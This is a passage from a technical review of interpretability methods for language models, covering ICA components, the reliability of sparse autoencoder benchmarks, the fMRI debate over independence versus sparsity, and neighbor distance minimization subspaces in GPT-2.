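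The components can also help analyze a single word in context. Liu and Han wrote a paragraph that used "bank" twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. In GPT-2's embedding table, all four have the same components, since the word is the same. At the "bank" following "sitting on the grassy", the later layers had strong components for water, places and sitting. At the last "bank", which also meant a river bank, financial components were still strong. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the sentence had just mentioned a bank with counters and vaults, and the model had not yet processed the words that make the meaning clear.

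### How strong is the evidence from labels?

A second auditor tested the 127 high-confidence labels by writing new pairs of sentences for each component, running the model on them and scoring the label from 0 to 10. The auditor found support for 121 labels and partial support for the other 6, and 112 of the 127 scored at least 8. The auditor also made many labels more specific, for example changing "Scientific research, Citation" to the full stop at the end of a title in a scientific reference.

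This is good evidence that the labels predict how the components behave on new sentences, at least when the sentences are clear examples. It is weaker evidence that two people would arrive at the same interpretation, because the second auditor saw the first label before testing it. Liu and Han also don't report blinding the first annotators, who may have looked harder for a meaning if they knew that a direction came from a method designed to find meaningful ones.

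A Gemma component that annotators labeled "Female-centered narrative" has an absolute cosine of 0.73 with an SAE feature whose public label was about positive affirmations and encouragement. Liu and Han found that the SAE feature was more active on sentences about a woman's interests than on the same sentences with a male pronoun (99.5 against 77.0), and they conclude that the public label was incomplete. Their test supports this, but it also shows how similar examples can lead to two plausible labels.

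The larger gap is that the labeling had no control. Liu and Han compared the kurtosis of random directions with that of their components, but they did not ask annotators to label random directions or SAE features in the same way, so the result of 142 out of 150 has no baseline. The inputs with the largest values along a random direction might also share a word or a topic, and an annotator who can keep revising a label might find it.

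Automated labelling scores need a baseline. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. In one test, a language model labels features and a second model uses the labels to predict which passages will activate them. A trained SAE for Gemma scored 0.790. Chanin then gave the SAE random weights and adjusted its threshold so that about as many entries were active as before, and it still scored 0.694. An SAE with no learned features can therefore get most of the trained SAE's score. The trained SAE was still clearly better in this test, although Chanin also cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features matched trained ones.

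A better experiment would mix ICA components with SAE features, PCA directions and random directions, and hide their origin from the annotators who label them. A second group could then use only the labels to predict the features' values on new text. This would also show how well the labels describe ordinary values. Both rounds of Liu and Han's audit relied mainly on sentences chosen to produce very large or very small values.

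Sampling components evenly may also make individual inputs seem easier to interpret than they are, because understanding a token requires labels for the components that are strong there. In Gemma's decomposition of the four uses of "bank", several of the five strongest components at a token have only a question mark as a label.

### Do a few components carry useful information?

Liu and Han also used two SAEBench tests that don't depend on labels for the components. The first is sparse probing. For a known category, such as news articles about world affairs, the tester chooses the k features whose average values differ most between articles in the category and the rest. A linear classifier, or probe, then classifies new articles using only those k features. If it is accurate with a small k, the information about the category is concentrated in a few features. To treat ICA like an SAE, whose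 feature values can't be negative, Liu and Han split each component into its positive and negative sides.

On average over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with public SAEs in all three models and consistently better than PCA. It also beat ITDA, a method that builds a dictionary with little training. On one Gemma layer, ICA did better than Matryoshka SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries. ICA's performance is more impressive because it gave the tester far fewer features to choose from than the large public SAEs did.

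Chanin's audit suggests that differences in sparse probing scores should be interpreted carefully. With five features, his SAE with random weights reached an accuracy of 0.744, compared with 0.858 for the trained SAE, so the range between random and trained is fairly narrow. With one feature, two scores, each from a single run, must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. But on artificial data with known features, sparse probing scores tracked the true quality of SAEs reasonably well.

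The comparison with PCA is the most informative for ICA because, if both use the same number of dimensions, they differ only by a rotation after whitening. The probes' better accuracy with ICA then comes from the axes FastICA found, as in the experiment on cell images. This result extends the finding of Honkela and colleagues from grammatical categories to topics, professions and other properties in modern language models.

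### Changing one thing at a time

The second test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), measures whether a few features can be removed without disturbing others. The tester trains a probe for each of several classes, such as professions. For one class, they set the N most relevant features to zero and measure how much the accuracy of that class's probe falls. They then subtract the average fall for the other probes. A high score means the features affect the intended class and little else.

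In all three models, ICA did better than public SAEs when N was small or moderate. At larger N, the SAEs caught up with ICA and sometimes did better. Liu and Han (2026) explain on the *ICA Lens* project page that at N = 500, the test removes a much larger share of ICA's compact set, so side effects rise. If a GPT-2 layer has all 768 components, splitting each into a positive and a negative side gives 1,536 features, and 500 is about a third of them. In an SAE with 32,000 entries, 500 is less than 2%.

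However, the test is least reliable at the small budgets where ICA does best. Chanin ran it five times on the same Gemma SAE, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of the scores was 39% of their average at N = 10, 23% at N = 50, and 2.8% at N = 500. At N = 50, the average score was 0.094, and the scores of two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by 0.083 before we could tell the SAEs apart.

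More runs would reduce the noise, but Chanin also found that the test may not measure SAE quality. He trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features, so he could compare each score with how well the SAE had recovered the true directions. The rank correlation between the two was −0.03 at N = 10, 0.46 at N = 100 and 0.60 at N = 500. When he measured quality by whether the SAE's entries were active on the right inputs, the correlation was negative at all three values of N. On Gemma, the TPP scores at N = 50 and above fell during training, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse.

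ICA's advantage appears in three different models, so random variation alone is unlikely to explain it. But a higher TPP score at N = 10 isn't good evidence of better features, and ICA no longer has a clear lead at N = 500, where the scores are more stable. Chanin tested only SAEs, so TPP could work better for ICA, though nobody has shown that it does. Liu and Han cite his audit and say that TPP should not be used alone to measure feature quality. For now, the sparse probing results should be given more weight than the TPP results.

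### Overlap with sparse autoencoders

In Liu and Han's comparison, most ICA components aligned only moderately with their closest SAE features, so findings from the large literature on SAE features may not apply to them. For each component, they compared its writing direction with every decoder direction of a public SAE for the same layer and recorded the largest absolute cosine. Among the components in the labelling study, the median was 0.44 for GPT-2, 0.43 for Gemma and 0.42 for Qwen, and the highest values were between 0.68 and 0.75.

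By chance alone, the best match for a random direction among 30,000 random candidates in 768 dimensions has an absolute cosine of about 0.15. The median for GPT-2 is well above this, so chance doesn't explain the overlap. The lowest value in the GPT-2 sample, 0.10, is no better than chance. It belongs to the component labelled "Water, Removed", which the annotators had labelled with high confidence and whose label the second auditor supported (8 out of 10). A component can therefore be interpretable without a matching SAE feature.

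In the examples that Liu and Han examined, SAE features with moderate or high overlap were usually active on the passage where the ICA component was strongest, while those with low overlap were not. SAE features and ICA components also varied differently along a sentence. In a sentence about withdrawing cash, the selected SAE features mostly peaked at a single token or short phrase, while a financial ICA component was active at "bank" and stayed active around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". An SAE might represent the same passage with several narrower features.

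FastICA can't find those narrower features in addition to the broad ones, because it returns at most as many components as the representation has dimensions. If a layer of GPT-2 stores thousands of features in superposition, 768 components can't give each feature its own direction, so some features must be missing or share a component with others, even if most components are easy to label. The limit is stricter in layers where Liu and Han had to reduce the number of components to make FastICA converge. Edits in those layers also rely on an approximate inverse, because the components no longer span the whole space. Liu and Han therefore recommend ICA as a first look at a model, to help decide where a larger dictionary would be worth training.

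## Is it independence or sparsity that makes components interpretable?

ICA looks for independent components, but many of the components it finds are also sparse, which means that they are close to zero on most inputs and far from zero on a few. A component that responds strongly to only a few inputs might be easy to label even if it depends on the other components. Sparsity might therefore explain some of the success that researchers often credit to independence.

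### Where ICA and sparse coding coincide

Sparse coding describes each input as a weighted sum of dictionary directions and tries to keep most of the weights at or near zero. It chooses the dictionary A and the values s to minimise the average over inputs of

‖x − As‖²/(2σ²) + α(|s₁| + |s₂| + …),

where σ is the assumed noise level and α is the price of activity. A sparse autoencoder is similar, but it trains an encoder to compute the values in one step.

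ICA leads to the same penalty if we assume each source has the heavy-tailed Laplace density, proportional to exp(−α|s|). On whitened data, with the unmixing matrix restricted to rotations, the most likely rotation minimises the average of |y₁| + |y₂| + …, where the y's are the outputs. In sparse coding with a square, invertible dictionary A, only s = A⁻¹x reconstructs x exactly, so the coefficients must approach A⁻¹x as the noise shrinks to zero. If the dictionary must also be a rotation, the two methods solve the same problem in that limit.

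Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, derive this penalty from independent heavy-tailed sources with Gaussian noise. They suggest that it may explain why Infomax and FastICA are good at finding sparse components. The derivation uses independence, since the penalty is a sum only because the assumed density is a product. But minimising the sum can also pick out sparse sources that are dependent, such as the two values behind the shared switch.

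Independence and sparsity can conflict when the sources don't have heavy tails. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1. Their average absolute values add up to 2. The scaled sum and difference, (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, are each zero half the time, and the same total for them is only 1.41. A method that minimises this total therefore selects the sum and difference, even though they are dependent. Exactly one of them is nonzero on every input, and their mutual information is 1 bit. Kurtosis-based FastICA selects the original signs, because their excess kurtosis of −2 is further from zero than the −1 of the sum and difference. So ICA amounts to sparse coding only when its source model has heavy tails.

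ICA and sparse coding also differ when the dictionary has more directions than the data have dimensions. For example, let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so that they add up to zero. The vector a₁ can then be written as a₁ itself or as −a₂ − a₃. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, so sparse coding, which penalizes this sum, uses the first. In ICA, the penalty helps determine the axes, and the inverse matrix then gives the readings. With an overcomplete dictionary, the penalty must also determine the readings. Three linear readings of a plane with nonzero variance cannot all be uncorrelated, so they cannot all be independent.

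### Boxes that overlap by the right amount

Daubechies and colleagues asked why ICA works on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through blood oxygen in small volumes called voxels. Each source is a map of activity over the brain. Independence is defined across voxels, so a voxel plays the role that an input plays for a neural network.

To separate independence from sparsity, they built two artificial maps of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a rectangular active box. Pixel values varied randomly around 2 inside the box and around −1 outside it. The algorithms received two weighted sums of the maps.

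The overlap between the boxes determines whether the maps are independent. In the basic example, the boxes contain 1,500 and 2,000 pixels and share 300. The second box covers 20% of the first box and 20% of the whole grid, so a pixel in the first box is as likely to be in the second as any other pixel. If the boxes don't overlap, the maps are dependent, because a pixel in one box can't be in the other.

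Infomax and FastICA separated the independent maps when active and background pixels were equally variable. When Daubechies and colleagues halved the spread of the active pixels' values, both algorithms failed, although the maps were still independent. They succeeded again when the boxes of active pixels no longer overlapped, which made the maps dependent. A more flexible algorithm, which learned the distribution of each source, recovered the independent maps but did less well on the non-overlapping ones.

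They then shifted one box in small steps and repeated the test with small boxes (4% and 5% of the grid), medium boxes (15% and 20%), and large boxes (48% and 50%). With small boxes, both algorithms worked at every shift, even when the overlap was large. With medium and large boxes, FastICA worked best when the maps were independent, while Infomax worked only when the boxes overlapped barely or not at all. Daubechies and colleagues concluded that sparsity mattered much more than independence.

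### What the reply explains

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, objected that these tests had misidentified the sources. An ICA source is the whole map, including the background, but Daubechies and colleagues had tried to match the distribution of the active pixels to the one Infomax assumes. In the medium and large cases, the whole map's distribution had two peaks and almost zero excess kurtosis, and neither algorithm, as configured, suits such sources.

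This also explains why the spread of the active pixels mattered. The excess kurtosis of the two medium maps works out at about 0.8 and 0.6 with the original spread, whereas Calhoun and colleagues measured 0.26 and 0.09 with the spread halved. The maps were still independent but much harder for these algorithms to distinguish from Gaussian sources.

Calhoun and colleagues then repeated the test with only independent sources and many random mixing matrices. They added a version of Infomax for light-tailed sources and ICA-EBM, which adapts to light-tailed or heavy-tailed sources. The table shows each algorithm's separation error, which is 0 for perfect separation. They considered an error below 0.1 good.

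| Active box | Excess kurtosis of the two maps | FastICA | Infomax (heavy tails) | Infomax (light tails) | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Calhoun and colleagues emphasise the last row, where FastICA and the heavy-tailed Infomax did best. Almost the whole grid was active there, so these maps are the least sparse by the definition Daubechies and colleagues used. But most pixel values in such a map lie fairly close to its average, and the few background pixels lie far from it, so the map is still sparse in the sense that matters for heavy tails. Calhoun and colleagues also point out that sparsity depends on which value is treated as zero.

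The large boxes are better evidence for independence. About half the pixels are active, the excess kurtosis is near zero, and the maps are not sparse whichever value is treated as zero. ICA-EBM and the light-tailed Infomax still recover them almost perfectly. ICA can therefore work without sparsity if its source model is suitable, as expected from Comon's theorem.

The reply doesn't explain why the algorithms separated the two maps when they were dependent but failed when they were independent. Moving a box doesn't change the distribution of either map, so each map had the same kurtosis in both cases. Calhoun and colleagues tested only independent sources.

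But the dependence was weak. The random variation within each region is large compared with the difference between regions, so the correlation between the two separated medium maps is only about −0.07. Even if one small box covers 380 of the other's 400 pixels, the correlation is only about 0.09. Recovering these maps therefore does not show that the algorithms work when dependence is strong.

### Dependent sources that ICA can find

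Another example from Daubechies and colleagues has much stronger dependence. Each data point lies mostly along one of two directions, a and b. In the version where both directions are equally likely, half the points have a value along a drawn from a wide Gaussian and a value along b drawn from a Gaussian one-tenth as wide. The widths are swapped for the other half. Infomax and FastICA found both directions. Daubechies and colleagues described the components as Gaussian, and they attributed the success to sparsity because ICA can't separate Gaussian sources.

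Calhoun and colleagues showed that the sources are not Gaussian. Each alternates between a wide and a narrow Gaussian, which gives it heavy tails (the excess kurtosis is 3.1 for one and 3.5 for the other). ICA should be able to find such sources, so the example doesn't contradict the theory in the way Daubechies and colleagues claimed.

Still, the sources are far from independent, because one is narrow whenever the other is wide. After both are scaled to variance 1, the average product of their squares is about 0.04, but it would be 1 if they were independent. The outputs along the correct directions are still less dependent than those after a 45-degree rotation in whitened space, which makes each output exactly Gaussian. Calhoun and colleagues can therefore fairly describe choosing the correct directions as selecting for maximal independence, and Daubechies and colleagues accept that the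 algorithms may find the least dependent decomposition. But the least dependent outputs can still be strongly dependent, so recovering the right directions doesn't show that the sources were independent.

### The brain-imaging experiments

Daubechies and colleagues also tried to reproduce the box tests with brain recordings. Three people watched a disc on which two wedge-shaped checkerboards flashed at different times. Each wedge covered 120 of the disc's 360 degrees, so an overlap of 40 degrees made the wedges independent across the disc. They compared this overlap with a larger one and with no overlap. They ran ICA on the brain region that responded to the disc, on a larger region and on the whole brain. They then compared the results with maps from recordings in which each wedge appeared alone.

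The independent arrangement had little or no advantage. The algorithms usually did better as the region grew and the active areas took up a smaller share of it. But reducing that share also changes the kurtosis. An on-off map that is active in a third of the voxels has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, while one active in a twentieth has an excess kurtosis of 15. A heavy-tailed source model fits the second map much better. The experiment therefore shows that small active areas help these algorithms, but not whether the cause is sparsity itself or a better match with the assumed distribution.

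In another test, they used brain recordings of people looking at pictures from eight categories, such as faces, houses and shoes. The patterns for these categories overlap heavily, so they are unlikely to be independent. From the original recordings, ICA found one component for looking at pictures in general and couldn't separate the categories. When the researchers gave it recordings grouped by category, the resulting patterns identified the category with 89% accuracy with Infomax and 82% with FastICA, compared with 96% in the original study. A component can carry useful information without being independent, although here the researchers had already separated the categories for the algorithm.

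Daubechies and colleagues report that their flexible algorithm performed poorly on fMRI data. Calhoun and colleagues object that the article gives no evidence for this claim, and cite later work in which other flexible algorithms outperformed both Infomax and FastICA.

### When more independence gives better sources

The best evidence that independence matters comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. *Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar* (Delorme, Palmer and colleagues, 2012) applied 22 algorithms to 71-channel EEG recordings from 13 people. For each algorithm, it measured the mutual information reduction, which is how much less total correlation the components have than the original channels.

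Delorme and colleagues also checked whether the components were physically plausible. Nearby neurons in the cortex connect far more with one another than with distant ones, so a small patch can be active almost in unison while remaining nearly independent of other patches. At the scalp, the electric field of such a patch looks like that of a single dipole, a pair of opposite charges close together. They counted the components whose scalp pattern matched that of a single dipole. None of the algorithms used electrode positions, so they were not designed to produce these patterns.

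| Algorithm | Mutual information reduction (kilobits per second) | Components close to a single dipole |
|---|---|---|
| AMICA | 43.12 | 48.6% |
| Infomax | 43.07 | 41.6% |
| FastICA | 42.71 | 35.5% |
| SOBI | 42.51 | 24.5% |
| PCA | 41.86 | 4.4% |

SOBI uses correlations between the signals at different time delays, while AMICA is a likelihood method that learns each source's distribution. PCA achieves 97% of AMICA's reduction in total correlation, but the proportion of plausible sources is about eleven times higher with AMICA. A small reduction in total correlation can therefore accompany a large change in what the components represent.

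Across 18 of the 22 algorithms, the average mutual information reduction explained 96% of the variation in the share of near-dipolar components, with a match defined more strictly than in the table. The relationship was weaker within individual recordings, where it was positive in 12 of the 13 and a straight line explained 64% of the variation on average.

The near-perfect relationship applies to a selected group of algorithms, and the four left out of the main comparison don't fit it. One of these, sphering, whitens the data without any further rotation. It produced 87% near-dipolar components while removing less dependence than FastICA. Delorme and colleagues had a good reason to exclude it, since sphering almost automatically gives each component a simple pattern centred on one electrode, wherever the true source is. The other three removed less dependence than PCA, and the researchers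 could not explain why. One of them, ERICA, removed the least of all but still had 39.7% near-dipolar components, more than FastICA.

This result also doesn't separate the effect of independence from that of non-Gaussianity. For algorithms that only rotate whitened data, reducing total correlation is equivalent to increasing the total non-Gaussianity of the outputs. If the sources are mostly heavy-tailed, more independent outputs will usually be sparser too. The result supports using independence to find physical sources in EEG, where anatomy gives a reason to expect nearly independent patches of cortex. Nobody has established a comparable reason to expect the features of a language model to be nearly independent.

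### Related meanings that remain dependent

The average product of squares from the alternating example is also a useful measure of the dependence that remains between components of embeddings. For components Sᵢ and Sⱼ with variance 1, it is E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²), which equals 1 if they are independent. It is 10 for the two variables behind the shared switch, because they are active together. A value below 1 means that one component tends to be small when the other is large.

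*Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) interprets high values as a sign that two components have related meanings. One component for dishes had a particularly high value with a component for beer, but its value with a component for "polymath", which has no obvious connection to dishes, was close to 1.

If the labels are right, these components are interpretable even though they are not independent. For example, a single direction can stand for dishes without being independent of the direction for beer. The remaining dependence shows which meanings tend to occur together, and topographic ICA uses this kind of dependence to arrange its components.

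A value of 1 isn't proof of independence, though, because it only rules out correlation between the squares.

### What kurtosis tells us about language models

Liu and Han measured the excess kurtosis of their ICA components in language models but did not report how dependent the components were on each other. Their results therefore show that FastICA found non-Gaussian directions, but they don't show how close the components are to being independent.

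Their list of 150 labelled components does suggest a link between kurtosis and interpretability. Ten of the components had an excess kurtosis below 2, and annotators labelled only one of those with high confidence. It was a Gemma component for phrases such as "during" followed by a time and a change or event, with an excess kurtosis of 1.2. Of the other 140 components, 126 received high-confidence labels.

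Both explanations predict that nearly Gaussian components will be hard to interpret. Under the independence explanation, this is because ICA can't reliably tell them apart from mixtures, while under the sparsity explanation it is because no small group of inputs stands out.

Liu and Han's explanation is that components with high kurtosis tend to depend on less preceding text, which makes their triggers easier to see. GPT-2's component for the word "after" has an excess kurtosis of 298 and depends only on that word. Gemma's component for one of two recently mentioned alternatives has an excess kurtosis of 9.8 and depends on between eight and nine tokens on average. On this account, components with high kurtosis are easier to explain, but not necessarily more important to the model. Liu and Han treat the relationship only as a correlation.

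The test for how much text a component needs may have produced part of the correlation, because it requires the component to be among the 15 strongest at a token. All components have the same variance, so one with heavy tails can reach much larger values and enter the top 15 more easily. A nearly Gaussian component may never enter the top 15, even when the model has all the text it needs. Measuring how much text brings each component back to, say, half its original value would avoid this problem.

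Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also provide some evidence for sparsity. Liu and Han cite earlier work in which SAE features with higher kurtosis received better automated interpretability scores, although SAE training doesn't penalise dependence between features. But that comparison doesn't control for dependence, so the features with heavier tails might also have been more independent.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

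Researchers could test this by comparing pairs of components from the same ICA run that have similar kurtosis and similar context requirements but differ in how much they depend on the other components. Comparing one rotation of whitened data with another can't settle the question, because lower total correlation always comes with greater total non-Gaussianity. A suitable measure of dependence would be mutual information with each of the other components, minus its value after shuffling. Calhoun and colleagues list estimated mutual information of about 0.07 to 0.09 between sources they had generated independently, which suggests how large the shuffled value might be.

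Annotators would then label the components and test the labels blind, as in the experiment proposed for comparing ICA with random directions. If independence makes components interpretable, the less dependent member of each pair should receive the more accurate label. If sparsity does, label accuracy should differ little within these pairs and clearly within pairs matched on dependence but not on kurtosis. The second set of pairs would also need to be matched on the amount of context, because the components with the heaviest tails often respond to a single word.

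A test with balanced properties would separate the explanations more directly. Suppose half the documents in a collection use British spelling and the rest American, half are about sport, and all four combinations are equally common. The two properties are then independent, but neither is rare. If a model represents each as a direction with values of +1 and −1, they behave like the random signs above. Researchers could run kurtosis-based FastICA on the whitened representations, then run a second search that minimises the average absolute value of the outputs. FastICA should favour separate directions for spelling and sport, while the second search should favour their sum and difference. The sum is nonzero only for British-spelling documents about sport and American-spelling documents about other subjects, and the difference is nonzero only for the other two combinations.

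## How can independent subspaces be found inside a language model?

Spelling and sport, the properties in the proposed test, take two values each, but many of the properties a language model represents take thousands. The previous token, for example, can be any word or word fragment in the vocabulary, but only one at a time. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) bases its method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), on this observation. NDM divides a representation into subspaces without using labels. Ideally, each subspace would work like a variable in a program, which can hold many values but only one at a time.

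### Groups of features that exclude one another

Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusion may be a more fundamental explanation of superposition than sparsity, the usual one. Two features that never occur together can have overlapping directions with little loss, even if one or the other is always active. Features that often occur together interfere when their directions overlap, so training should make those directions more orthogonal.

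In the ideal case, the features form groups in which at most one feature is active at a time, and which one is active is independent of the other groups. Each group can then have its own subspace, with its features in superposition there and the subspaces orthogonal to each other. ISA would also treat such a group as one unit, but the definition by Engels and colleagues would split it, as it does with dog breeds.

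Huang and Hahn tested this idea on a small network that compresses 40 feature values into 12 numbers and then reconstructs the original values. The features formed two groups of 20. Each group had no active feature a quarter of the time, and otherwise one random feature in the group took a value between 0 and 1. The trained network left 5.9% of the variance unexplained and represented the two groups in orthogonal subspaces, though the subspaces were less exactly orthogonal in some other settings.

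### How neighbor distance minimization works

Suppose three mutually exclusive features lie in a horizontal plane and two others lie along the vertical axis. Every representation is then a sum of at most one horizontal and one vertical feature. In the horizontal plane the points fall on three lines, so most have a close neighbour. If we group one of the horizontal axes with the vertical axis instead, the points spread out over a plane and their neighbours are further away. NDM looks for the division that keeps neighbours close:

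1. Collect representations from one layer and choose a starting size for the subspaces. For GPT-2's 768 dimensions, Huang and Hahn start with 24 subspaces of 32 dimensions.
2. Multiply each representation by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space, and split the new coordinates into the subspaces.
3. Within each subspace, find the nearest other point for each input. The best GPT-2 setting searches about 410,000 representations.
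4. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the average distance to the nearest neighbour, summed over the subspaces.
5. At regular intervals, estimate the mutual information between each pair of subspaces and divide it by the sum of their dimensions. Merge the pairs with the highest values above a threshold, then continue training.
6. Stop when no pair is above the threshold.

The estimator in step 5 comes from *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) and is based on neighbour distances. It compares the separate entropies of two subspaces with their joint entropy, using a similar distance scale for all three so that the errors partly cancel. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) says that the estimator's theoretical properties are unknown but that it performs relatively well in practice.

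Merging subspaces can't increase the total correlation between them, and merging them all into one would leave no dependence to measure. The number of subspaces therefore depends on the threshold, as the group sizes did in Theis's algorithm. The best threshold for GPT-2 was 0.04 per dimension. At this threshold, subspaces of 128 and 96 dimensions can stay separate while sharing up to 0.04 × 224, or about 9 nats, which is enough to identify one of about 7,800 equally likely tokens.

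### Does the objective reduce total correlation?

Huang and Hahn also justify NDM without assuming exclusive groups. Small neighbour distances indicate low entropy. Because R is orthogonal, reducing the entropies of the separate subspaces reduces their total correlation, as in ICA on whitened data.

The weak link is the step from distance to entropy. Let rₛ be the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour in subspace s, which has dₛ dimensions. With S subspaces, NDM minimises

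L = E[r₁] + … + E[r_S].

The standard estimate of entropy, as *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) gives it, multiplies the logarithm of the distance by the dimension. Up to a constant, the total correlation is then

d₁E[log r₁] + … + d_S E[log r_S].

Huang and Hahn's entropy formula includes the logarithm but not the dimension, and their objective includes neither. They report that adding the logarithm to the objective did not help in preliminary experiments.

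If all the subspaces have the same size, the second sum is at most d log(L/S), where d is the dimension of the whole representation, because an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. Reducing L lowers this upper bound, but the total correlation can still rise below it.

The difference is greatest in one dimension. Where the density of a coordinate is p, the nearest of N points is about 1/(2Np) away. When we average this over the points, p cancels, leaving the length of the coordinate's range divided by 2N. A coordinate that is almost always near zero has the same score as one spread evenly over the same range, although the first has much lower entropy. In more dimensions, the density does affect the average distance, and the smallest subspaces in the language-model experiments have 32 dimensions.

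The NDM objective also omits the entropy estimate's weighting by dimension, which matters once merging has made the subspaces unequal in size. Suppose neighbours are typically 20 apart in a subspace of 128 dimensions and 10 apart in one of 32. A rotation shortens the distances in the larger subspace by 1% and lengthens those in the smaller one by 3%. The entropy estimate changes by 128 log 0.99 + 32 log 1.03, or about −0.34 nats, so the total correlation falls. But the sum of the distances, which NDM minimises, rises from 30 to 30.1, so NDM would keep the original arrangement even though its subspaces are more dependent.

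Small subspaces can therefore have too much influence. When Huang and Hahn measured distance by cosine similarity, training focused on the small subspaces and somewhat neglected the large ones. Weighting each subspace by its dimension corrected this. Their main results use Euclidean distance, and the formula for it has no such weights. Euclidean distances do tend to grow with dimension, but more slowly than the entropy formula requires.

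The spread of the values also affects the objective. In one GPT-2 partition, the variances of two 32-dimensional subspaces differ by a factor of 16. If their distributions have the same shape, distances in the higher-variance subspace are four times those in the other. Changing the distances by 1% then affects the objective four times as much in the higher-variance subspace, although it changes the entropy of either subspace by the same amount.

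NDM's objective is therefore only a rough guide to total correlation. Training on it does seem to reduce dependence, since the estimated mutual information between GPT-2 subspaces was much lower after training than between equally large groups of the original coordinates. Huang and Hahn also tried to reduce mutual information more directly, by training a neural network to estimate it while adjusting R to lower the estimate, but this had no significant effect. A variant that made one subspace hard to reconstruct from another worked better, but still left much more dependence than a version of NDM. Huang and Hahn suggest that these alternatives may have failed because they are difficult to optimise.

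### Recovering known groups

In the small network with 40 features, NDM started with six two-dimensional subspaces. After training, and before any merging, each contained features from only one group. Merging them then produced two six-dimensional subspaces, one per group. Each group occupied only five dimensions, but R has to divide up all 12 dimensions, and merging two-dimensional subspaces can only give even sizes.

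The merging criterion also worked well in a network with four groups. Midway through training, two pairs of subspaces from the same group had mutual information of 0.55 and 0.49 per dimension, while every other pair was below 0.03. With 160 features in 32 dimensions, or 400 in 64, the result was close to the true division. Huang and Hahn attribute the errors mainly to R getting stuck before it had separated every group. These tests used only networks whose groups were clearly orthogonal, so they show that NDM can find such a structure but not that language models have one.

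### Five tests on GPT-2

The true groups are unknown in a language model, so Huang and Hahn used tasks for which earlier studies had traced information through GPT-2. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another is to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

They tested each subspace by patching. They ran the model on a normal input and on an altered one, with the names swapped or the starting year changed. They then repeated the normal run, replacing the coordinates of one subspace with those from the altered run, and measured how much the output changed. If one subspace holds the altered information, patching it should have a large effect and patching the others should have little effect.

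The Gini coefficient summarises how concentrated the effects are. It is 0 when every subspace has the same effect and 1 − 1/S when only one of S subspaces has any effect. The coefficient could be high just because one large subspace holds almost everything, so Huang and Hahn also computed it after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension, and again after dividing by its variance. The table shows averages over the five tests.

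| Method | Effect | Effect per dimension | Effect per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| PCA, highest variance in the smallest subspaces | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| PCA, lowest variance in the smallest subspaces | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
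| Original coordinates | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

In the test with years, patching one 64-dimensional subspace reduced the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points. The largest effect among the other 12 subspaces was 5.4 points. The coefficient for these 13 effects is 0.72, and Huang and Hahn consider a value above 0.6 satisfactory.

NDM clearly outperforms PCA and random rotations, but its advantage over the SAE clusters comes almost entirely from the two adjusted scores. On the unadjusted score, the clusters did better in the layer 8 tests for the subject's position (0.73 against 0.63) and name (0.74 against 0.50). Their low score per dimension suggests that the effects were concentrated in large subspaces, which may also contain much other information. The clusters also formed only seven to nine subspaces per layer, compared with 11 to 13 for NDM, so their highest possible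 coefficient was slightly lower.

Huang and Hahn adapted the SAE clustering method of Engels and colleagues, which wasn't designed to divide up the whole space. They took the clusters in order and removed from each one any directions already assigned to earlier clusters. This makes the subspaces orthogonal even if the clusters' directions overlap, but it may damage the later subspaces.

The table shows each method's best setting, chosen using the same five tests that produced the scores. This makes the scores optimistic but doesn't explain the difference between them. All 24 NDM settings average 0.63, and 22 of them beat the best of the 13 reported SAE settings. NDM was more sensitive to the text it was trained on. With representations from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's own training data, the best settings scored about 0.61 instead of 0.71. The most independent subspaces can differ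 between collections of text.

None of the baselines is ICA or ISA, so we can't tell whether neighbour distances find better subspaces than ordinary ICA with its components grouped by mutual information. To compare them, we would use the same merging rule for both methods and hold out some of the circuit tests until all the settings were fixed.

### What the subspaces contain

To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn chose the representation of one token and searched about 1.2 million representations for others that pointed in a similar direction within that subspace. They then examined what the matching passages had in common. At layer 4 of GPT-2, the 11 subspaces included one for the previous token, one for the position in the text and one for the topic. Another encoded whether a less common token had occurred before, but encoded the current token when there was no such repetition. Two had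 no clear interpretation.

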